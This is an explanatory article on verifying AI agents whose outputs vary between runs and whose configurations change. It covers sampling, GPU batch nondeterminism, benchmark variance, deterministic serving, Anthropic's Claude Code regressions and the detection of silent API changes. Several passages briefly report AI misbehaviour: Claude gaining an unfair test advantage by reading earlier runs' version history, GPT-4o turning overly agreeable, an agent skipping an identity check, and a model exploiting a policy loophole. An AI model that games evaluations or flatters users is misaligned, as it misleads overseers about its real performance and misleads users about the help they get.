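# Verifying the reliability of AI agents that behave randomly and change over time

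## What it means to verify an agent that is random and keeps changing

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model until the agent stops. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and deal with customers, sometimes with nobody checking the individual steps. Verifying an agent means collecting evidence that it meets a stated requirement. For ordinary software, this mostly means testing a finished version, since the same input gives the same output and the program doesn't change until its developers release another version. But an agent can act differently each time it gets the same task, and how it makes decisions can change between tests because of a model update, new instructions or notes it has saved.

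### A refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy and its own saved notes on similar cases, and then pays the refund, refuses it, asks a question or passes the case to a person.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses nearly the same example and breaks each round of the loop into steps. Software assembles a text for the model from the customer's goal, the conversation so far, stored memory, the list of available tools and information about the surroundings, such as the state of the order database. The model produces an output, and a parser turns it into an action, such as a database query. The database then returns an observation, which becomes part of the starting state for the next round.

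The harness is the software around the model: the prompts, tool connections, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always covers the harness and the model working together. The agent's configuration is everything that determines how it decides at a given moment, including the model's weights and settings, the harness, the contents of memory and the tools. Adding one note to the refund agent's memory therefore creates a new configuration. A version is a configuration recorded well enough to be named and tested again.

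A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of outputs, actions and observations. Trajectories matter because the final result can look fine even when the agent did something wrong along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. No harm followed because the caller was the account holder, but another caller might guess a reference and change someone else's booking.

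### Reliability, verification and validation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the definition of reliability in its AI Risk Management Framework from an international standard, which defines it as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST is revising the framework, according to its *Measure* page, so the wording may change. For an agent, a workable version of this definition is a low failure rate under a stated operational profile. The failure rate is the probability that a run fails when tasks are drawn as they occur in use. The operational profile is the mix of tasks and conditions the agent meets in use. For a customer service agent, this includes how often customers report broken kettles, change their minds or dispute who broke an item, and how often the order database is slow.

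Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition carries over to agents. It needs an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and they find all three missing. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, it can encounter web pages and instructions that no designer listed, and the software, data and users around it change. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they call a working operationalisation for use while the field develops formal methods. Their objection is strongest for general-purpose agents that browse the web. A shop can count its past tickets and write down most of what it would call a failure. Even then, the distribution of demands is someone's claim, and a failure rate is hard to interpret unless that distribution is stated with it.

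Verification and validation are often confused. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, takes its definitions of both from the quality-management standard ISO 9000. Verification establishes whether a system meets the requirements its builders worked to, while validation establishes whether it meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowing the user and the setting. If the shop's rule is to refund damaged goods reported within 30 days, verification means checking that the agent follows the rule, and validation means asking whether 30 days makes sense for presents bought in November and opened at Christmas.

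Real cases fall on both sides. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the answer and ordered it to pay damages, in a case that Rabanser and colleagues recount. There the requirement was clear and the system departed from it. Anthropic reports something closer to a validation problem. Its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task in a benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, yet in Anthropic's view it had found the customer a better solution. (An airline might take a different view of the loophole.)

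NIST observes that people use some key testing terms inconsistently, even within AI. For example, "static validation" means testing one frozen version once and relying on the result from then on, but much of that testing is verification in the ISO sense.

### Randomness and change

The configuration sets the agent's decision logic, which is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in each situation. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with invented scores. Given the words "refund order please", the model assigns probability 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating the case, 0.142 to asking for clarification and 0.019 to denying the request. An agent that chooses actions at random according to these probabilities will usually look up the order, but about one time in fifty it will deny the request, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

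Write c(t) for the configuration at time t, x for the task and e for the environment, which includes the order records, the date and the customer's replies. A run R is then a draw from a probability distribution that c(t), x and e fix between them:

R ~ P( · | c(t), x, e)

Let f(c, x, e) be the probability that such a run fails, and let Q be the operational profile, which gives each pair of task and environment its share of the work. The failure rate is the average

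p(c, Q) = Σ Q(x, e) · f(c, x, e)

over all those pairs. If the agent writes to its memory during a run, c(t) stands for the configuration at the start, and the new note belongs to c(t+1).

Randomness is the spread of outcomes while c(t), x and e stay fixed. Change is the move from c(t) to c(t+1), which replaces the old distribution of outcomes with a different one. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate randomness with an agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the policy calls for approval, f for this request is around 0.4, though five runs give only a rough estimate. If the agent then saves a note recommending leniency after late deliveries and from then on approves nine in ten such requests, it has changed. A shop that sees an approval on Monday and a denial on Tuesday cannot tell from those two runs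 whether randomness or change caused the difference.

Agents with the same average p can also fail in different patterns. An agent that succeeds on 60% of runs may handle the same 60% of tasks every time and fail on the rest, or it may succeed on any task with probability 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues consider the first pattern far more manageable, since the shop can find the tasks the agent fails and route them to staff.

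Two measures of repeated success appear throughout the literature: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. The second comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. With a 75% chance of success on each run, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. Anyone judging a reliability claim should check which measure it uses, because the names are easy to confuse. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (2026), for example, describes pass^k as success in at least one of k attempts, which is pass@k.

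### What static validation takes for granted

Static validation rests on three assumptions: that a repeated test gives the same result, that the tested system is the one in use, and that the test tasks resemble real ones. The notation shows what each is worth. Let c(0) be the configuration that went through the test, Q_test the mix of test tasks, Q_use the mix in use, and p̂ the share of test runs that failed. The owner wants to know p(c(t), Q_use), the failure rate of the agent now at work on the tasks it now gets. The gap between that number and the test result splits into three parts:

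p̂ − p(c(t), Q_use) = [p̂ − p(c(0), Q_test)] + [p(c(0), Q_test) − p(c(0), Q_use)] + [p(c(0), Q_use) − p(c(t), Q_use)]

The first bracket is sampling error, the second is the mismatch between test tasks and real tasks, and the third is the effect of change over time. Static validation treats all three as zero.

Verification can't treat the random variation between runs as zero. The refund agent that approves three out of five identical requests would pass or fail a single test largely by chance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares this to flaky tests in conventional software, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the system. The remedy is to run the test many times. If the true failure rate is 2% and the runs are independent, the observed rate typically differs from it by about 1.4 percentage points with 100 runs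 and 0.14 points with 10,000.

The bracket for change does not depend on the number of runs. Suppose that after the test the shop's model provider ships an update, or a few hundred saved notes make the agent more generous, and the failure rate rises to 6%. The 10,000 runs still give a very precise estimate of 2%, but that estimate describes the agent as it was before the change. Only evidence about c(t) itself can help, either a record showing that nothing has changed since the test or a new test. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound partly because some AI systems evolve in use. When an agent rewrites its own memory or skills, no release marks the change. Huo and colleagues ask who audits it but leave the question open.

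Even on the first day, the tested system can also differ from the one in use. A tester may connect the refund agent to a dummy payment tool, or start it with an empty memory. Anthropic advises that the agent under test should work roughly as the agent in production does, and that every run should start from a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. For an agent that remembers past cases, the two pieces of advice conflict. If memory carries over between runs, the runs no longer come from one configuration. If the tester wipes it, the test covers an agent with no past, while the deployed agent has months of memories. Copying the live memory and restoring that copy before every run satisfies both, but the copy immediately starts to go out of date. The environment also needs to be copied and restored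 because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a rerun against a live order database is not the same experiment.

Test tasks also need to resemble real ones. Suppose the refund agent fails on 2% of plain cases and 20% of disputed ones. If disputes make up 5% of the test set, its measured failure rate is 2.9%. In January, when disputes make up 30% of the tickets, the same configuration fails 7.4% of the time. Testing more cases from the old mix would only confirm the 2.9%. The test conditions need to match real ones too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a database that, after an update, returns its fields in a new order and writes "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". An agent that relied on the old format now misreads the results, even though customers are asking for the same things as before.

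### Why nobody can prove the whole agent correct

A proof covering every possible run would make sampling unnecessary, but one obstacle is the number of possible runs. Models build text from word fragments called tokens. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. A refund conversation is longer than that, and each step also depends on what the customer writes and what the tools return.

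A proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a programmer can show from a few lines of ordinary code that the refund tool rejects every amount above a limit, whatever the model outputs. Such proofs work because the code has a structure that people can reason about. Neural networks are much harder to verify. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a proposal for checking agents as they run, describes formal verification of these networks as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Researchers have proved specific properties, such as a network's robustness to small adversarial changes in its input, but their techniques scale poorly. NIST states that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable".

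The other obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "a correct refund decision" has no complete definition. Unlimited computing power would not change that. In Anthropic's sketch of how a tester might grade a refund task, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid out no more than 100 dollars, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket within ten turns. A second language model judges whether the reply showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and drew on the actual policy. These checks are sensible when the customer deserves a refund, but when the policy excludes the customer, the coded checks would reward the wrong decision.

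Grading by results alone can also be unreliable. *τ-bench* mainly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. When a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, but refusing and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Even for this small, artificial airline, specialists made mistakes in writing down correct behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

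Verification is difficult partly because such work rarely has a single correct answer. Huo and colleagues call correctness here "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that several different replies to one customer can be equally acceptable, and which ones are may depend on who is asking. Anthropic settles for a practical standard, which accepts a test task if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a run. This standard makes it possible to grade individual runs, but it doesn't provide the formal specification that a theorem prover needs.

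Koohestani concludes that the question for agents is now how probable failure is within a given time or budget, rather than whether the system will fail. He adds that static analysis captures a system under a fixed set of assumptions, which can stop holding when an agent adapts to experience. This limitation applies to proofs as much as to tests, so even a complete proof of the refund agent would only be about c(0).

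## Why the same agent behaves differently from run to run

Two runs of the refund agent on the same message can end differently even when the shop freezes its model, prompts, notes and tools. Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes by where they enter the run: the choice of each token, the arithmetic on the server, the assembly of the model's input, the harness's handling of the output, and the replies from tools. Token choice and server arithmetic can vary even when c(t), x and e stay the same. If the model's input or a tool's reply differs, then c(t) or e was different.

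### Token sampling

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. Software turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, in which T is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly. In the toy refund example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.869 and cuts denials from about one run in 50 to one in 1,300. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95, the refund agent could never choose the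 denial.

A tester can remove this source of variation by fixing the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random number generator behind the draws. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, so if the model, input and arithmetic are also the same, the agent produces the same tokens. Customers of a hosted model have less control. OpenAI accepts a seed and returns a fingerprint of the system that served the request, but it promises only "mostly consistent" results (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, *Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

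### How other people's requests change the answer

Greedy decoding often gives different text from run to run, even though it involves no random draw. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives the clearest explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model does a huge number of additions. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

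The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up the numbers for its own share of the requests. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and combine the subtotals. This changes the rounding, and so the last digits of the scores.

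The server returns exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests, but customers can't control what others are asking, so the result looks random to each of them. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular theory that the randomness comes from cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication on a GPU gave identical bits 1,000 times in a row, and the computations that produce a model's output rarely use the kind of addition that depends on which core finishes first. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, still list parallel thread scheduling among the causes. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text twice on its own as a control, and the model's preferred token never changed. This favours the explanation that outputs vary with which requests the server processes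 together.

A shift in the last digits changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts diverged further after that because each token depends on the ones before it.

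Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured these flips over 32,640 prediction steps from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, comparing the preferred token when a text ran alone with the preferred token when it ran in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed 62 times, or in 0.19% of steps. Every flip occurred where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, although such near-ties made up only 4.3% of steps. If flips occurred independently at a rate of 0.19%, a reply of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one about 85% of the time. Rougher checks on two 7-billion-parameter models gave higher rates, 0.42% and 1.04%.

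When the temperature is above 0, server load can change an agent's output even when no two tokens are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, on four open models and four types of processor, and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This follows from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens, a small shift d in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. So server load slightly alters the odds of each draw, and even with a fixed seed, a draw close to the boundary between two tokens can select a different one.

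These effects are easy to miss in a test. On one Qwen model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the leading scores at more than half of the steps when texts were 384 tokens long and batches held 8 or 16. It changed the gap at none of the steps when texts were 512 tokens long, because the software happened to add in the same order at that length. A tester who tried only 512 tokens would have missed the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs also change the responses.

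### What it costs to remove the numerical differences

The remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant GPU programs, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now offer deterministic modes that use the same idea.

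The slowdown varies a great deal. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured those modes on two models, each spread over four GPUs, and found they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because the other requests have to use the slower programs too.

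Newer methods slow the system down less. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast programs and fix only the choices that depend on the batch, which cut the running time to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal when they tuned the system for each load. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch and claims 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant methods. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the near-ties. The developers measured their own systems, so a buyer should repeat the measurements on the intended workload.

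A deterministic mode may also fail to make results exactly repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of token scores bit by bit. On a Llama model, three of the four vLLM and SGLang configurations they tested matched every time. On a Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, including one where the server reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. Agents depend heavily on that reuse because they resend a growing conversation at every step. A mismatched score doesn't always change a token, and the developers may never have promised more than batch invariance. Still, anyone who needs exact repeatability has to test for it with the model and settings they use.

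Qin and colleagues also built their own server and proved that it is deterministic, assuming that certain components, such as the compiler, work correctly. They could prove this because "the same bits every time" can be stated exactly, unlike "a correct refund decision". Their server is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

A customer of a hosted model usually can't choose any of this. The customer can record the model name and any fingerprint the provider returns, and measure the remaining variation by sending the same request many times at different hours.

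### Retrieved text, timeouts and live tools

Even a deterministic model can give a different answer when its input changes. Before each step, the refund agent's harness gathers text for the model, such as passages from the refund policy and notes on similar cases. If a colleague has edited the policy page or the search returns a different note, the model receives a different input on the second run, even if the customer's message is the same. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend freezing or replaying the whole assembled input, including the retrieved passages, the memory, the list of tools and the policies in force. This input is plain text and takes little space to store, but it contains customers' personal details, which the shop has to protect.

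Response times can also change what an agent does. If the harness waits ten seconds for the order database and the database answers in two on a quiet morning, the agent sees the order and pays the refund. If the database takes eleven seconds on a busy afternoon, the agent sees an error message and passes the case to a person. Retries can change the outcome too. If the payment tool completes a refund but its confirmation arrives too late, a second attempt could pay the customer twice. A tester can fix the rules for timeouts and retries and record when each one occurs, but can't control how long an outside service takes. It makes sense to cause these delays deliberately in tests, since a handful of ordinary runs may not include any.

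Live tools are the hardest to keep constant between runs, because the order database, the clock and the customer all change without any action by the agent. A tester can work from a copy of the database or play back recorded tool replies, but the recordings cover only the queries that the agent made in the original run. A copy of the database can answer new queries too, though the tester still has to guess how a customer would reply to a new question.

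If a shop's database is slow for 5% of requests, the shop should test with a slow database about 5% of the time to match its operational profile. Alternatively, it can test slow and normal conditions separately and weight the results by how often each occurs.

### How much agents vary in practice

The largest direct measurement of this variation comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a study from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The study tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at both its recommended temperature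 and temperature 0. Running all 500 tasks ten times in each of these 12 settings produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

The table gives the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation, in percentage points, across the ten sweeps.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
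| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within a single setting, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points on the strength of one sweep, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that such gains may be noise. If σ is the standard deviation between sweeps and Δ the true difference between two agents, the number of sweeps that each agent needs is roughly

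n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

for a test at the usual 5% significance level that detects a real difference 80% of the time. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 sweeps of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. The spread was larger in four of them, but ten sweeps give too rough an estimate of the standard deviation to prove an increase. Temperature 0 did lower the quality of DeepSWE-preview's work, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. So if an agent runs at 1.0 in production, a tester who sets the temperature to 0 to get cleaner results is testing a different configuration and may get a very different failure rate.

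Two attempts at the same task by DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent had typically diverged by the 5th token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B had to change how the Django web framework steps through pages of results. Their first 93 tokens were identical, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. The tools can't have caused the split, because it came before they had returned any output.

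Average success rates don't show how much run-to-run variation affects individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1). With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). It therefore failed about 47% of tasks on every attempt and solved the remaining 37% on some attempts but not others. The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where in theory a retry should change nothing.

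SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that some models had seen its problems in training and that many of the tasks it checked had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. These flaws undermine the scores as a measure of coding skill but do much less damage to the finding about variance, which compares an agent with itself on the same tasks and tests. A task that no solution can pass scores zero every time and adds no spread, and neither does one whose answer the model has memorised perfectly. The flaws could inflate the spread in one way. If a test accepts only one of two correct designs, an agent that alternates between them appears to succeed and fail at random, though its behaviour really did vary. The exact figures may not carry over to stronger models, to other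 kinds of work, or to agents that shorten or summarise the conversation, as many production agents do and neither harness did.

### Should agents be deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers shouldn't accept unexplained numerical differences just because language models are probabilistic. If an agent is repeatable, verifiers can tell randomness from change. Suppose the refund agent is repeatable, and it approves a request on Monday but denies it on Tuesday with the same inputs and tool replies. Its configuration must have changed. Developers can also replay a failed run to find its cause.

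But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues state that a server can meet their definition of determinism and still produce wrong outputs. Determinism makes f(c, x, e) either 0 or 1 for each task and environment, but the average failure rate p(c, Q) can stay as high as before. If the agent that approved three of five identical refund requests were made deterministic, it might approve every such request or deny every one. Greedy decoding helps when the wrong action is always the less likely one, but it can also make an agent worse, as DeepSWE-preview's lower scores at temperature 0 show.

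A deterministic agent can also change its answer when a customer words the request differently. Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four standard language tasks and then on reworded versions with the same correct answers. With greedy decoding, Claude's accuracy on the reworded versions was about 80% of its accuracy on the originals. Customers rarely send the same sentence twice, so a shop that gets identical results from identical messages has learned little about how the agent handles reworded ones.

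Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that deterministic inference should not be the normal way to run or test a model. They say that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that a single greedy answer hides both the other correct answers and the rare dangerous ones it could have given. The toy refund agent, for example, never denies the request in a greedy test but denies it in about one in 50 runs at temperature 1. They prefer that developers keep the distribution of outcomes stable from one set of runs to the next, though they accept exact determinism for debugging and regression testing.

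The point about rare failures is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that randomness makes a model more robust. It compares one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten sampled answers. With the vote, Claude kept more of its original accuracy on reworded questions (85% to 91%), but voting tends to correct occasional mistakes and requires ten times as many answers. Comparing the greedy answer with one sampled answer would have isolated the effect of sampling.

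Much of the disagreement comes from treating determinism and greedy decoding as the same thing. Joshi and colleagues define exact determinism so that it excludes sampling, but a server can sample at any temperature and still produce the same output each time if it fixes both the seed and the order in which it adds numbers. Xin and colleagues did this with two large models, whose sampled outputs were bit-for-bit identical when other requests shared the batch. A tester with such a server could run the refund agent under 1,000 seeds, count the failures and then rerun only the seeds that failed. The tester would still see the distribution of outcomes and could reproduce each failure, provided the tools gave the same replies. This method works only while the model, the serving software and the hardware stay the same, and a provider can replace any of them without changing the model's name.

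## How an agent's decision logic changes between tests

After an agent is tested, the model provider, the company that supplies the harness, the shop's own developers and the agent itself can all turn c(t) into c(t+1). Only some of these changes come with notice.

### Who makes the change, and who knows about it

| Who makes the change | Example | How a tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, announced | A new model replaces an old one | Release notes |
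| Model provider, unannounced | Retraining, new hardware or a new safety filter under the same name | Probing the model from outside |
| Supplier of the harness | A new default setting in a bought product | Release notes, if they mention it |
| The owner's developers | An edited prompt or a longer timeout | The owner's records |
| The agent | A saved note, a new tool or a retrained model | A log of everything the agent writes |

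Announced releases are the easiest changes to handle because they give the tester a date, but customers can still miss them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion, and recorded this in a public changelog. A customer who didn't read the changelog could keep using the old name and get answers from the new model.

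Other provider changes come without notice. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable in April 2025. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still held. Providers also test new configurations on some users or regions first, so a tester's account and the shop's live account may reach different systems on the same day.

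Some changes are mistakes or sabotage. In 2025, the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered standing instructions three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks that year and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The failure rate can also rise without a change in configuration, for example when disputed refunds become more common in January. The environment can also change. If the order database stops receiving updates from the courier, the refund agent will keep deciding refunds the same way, but from outdated delivery records. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual checks on uptime, speed and error rates don't detect stale search results, because the system still answers promptly.

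Testers sometimes have to decide whether something belongs to the configuration or the environment. It makes sense to count the refund policy as configuration, because the shop controls its text and the harness puts that text into the model's prompt. If the shop later reruns its old test on frozen tasks and records, the result won't reflect changes in the environment, though it may reflect changes in the configuration.

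### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connects one of the company's Claude models to a programmer's files and tools. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, posted on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. None of the changes altered a model's weights, and Anthropic says they did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models.

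On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests had detected slightly weaker results at medium effort, but also much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought the loss was worth accepting, but users disagreed. A message in the product had explained the change, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

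On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumes a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. The change was meant to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but a bug caused the software to clear it again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of its reasons, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

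The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and trial use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so a test that runs each task without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed the bug even when testing external builds. Finding the cause took more than a week.

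On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 on launch day got the new model and the new prompt together, so they couldn't tell from the results which had caused a change.

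A drop of this size is easy to miss. If "3%" means three percentage points, and the agent varies about as much as those Bjarnason and colleagues tested, you would have to run each version on 500 tasks about four times to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it used.

Users reported the problems. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the program or posted examples that others could reproduce.

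Anthropic says more of its staff will now use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and measure the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the agent less capable will go out gradually, after a longer trial period. Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the change that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it was only one bug, and Anthropic already knew about it. The whole account comes from Anthropic, and no outsider has published a check of it.

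### Detecting a changed model from outside

Customers who suspect an unannounced change to an OpenAI model can check the fingerprint returned with some responses, but a new fingerprint is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint identifies a stable configuration. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. This was true even for names that include a date, which developers treat as fixed versions. OpenAI now lists the fingerprint field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

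Token probabilities provide better evidence. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Server load makes these numbers fluctuate, so the method averages several responses from each period. If a_i is the average log probability of token i and n is the number of tokens, the difference between two periods is

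S = (1/n) · Σ | a_i(before) − a_i(after) |

To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools all the responses and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. If few random splits give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. In a laboratory test on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

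The same team then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It flagged a change only when S was far above its recent average for that endpoint and greater than 1. An S of 1 means that token probabilities shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but customers often rent from a hosting company.

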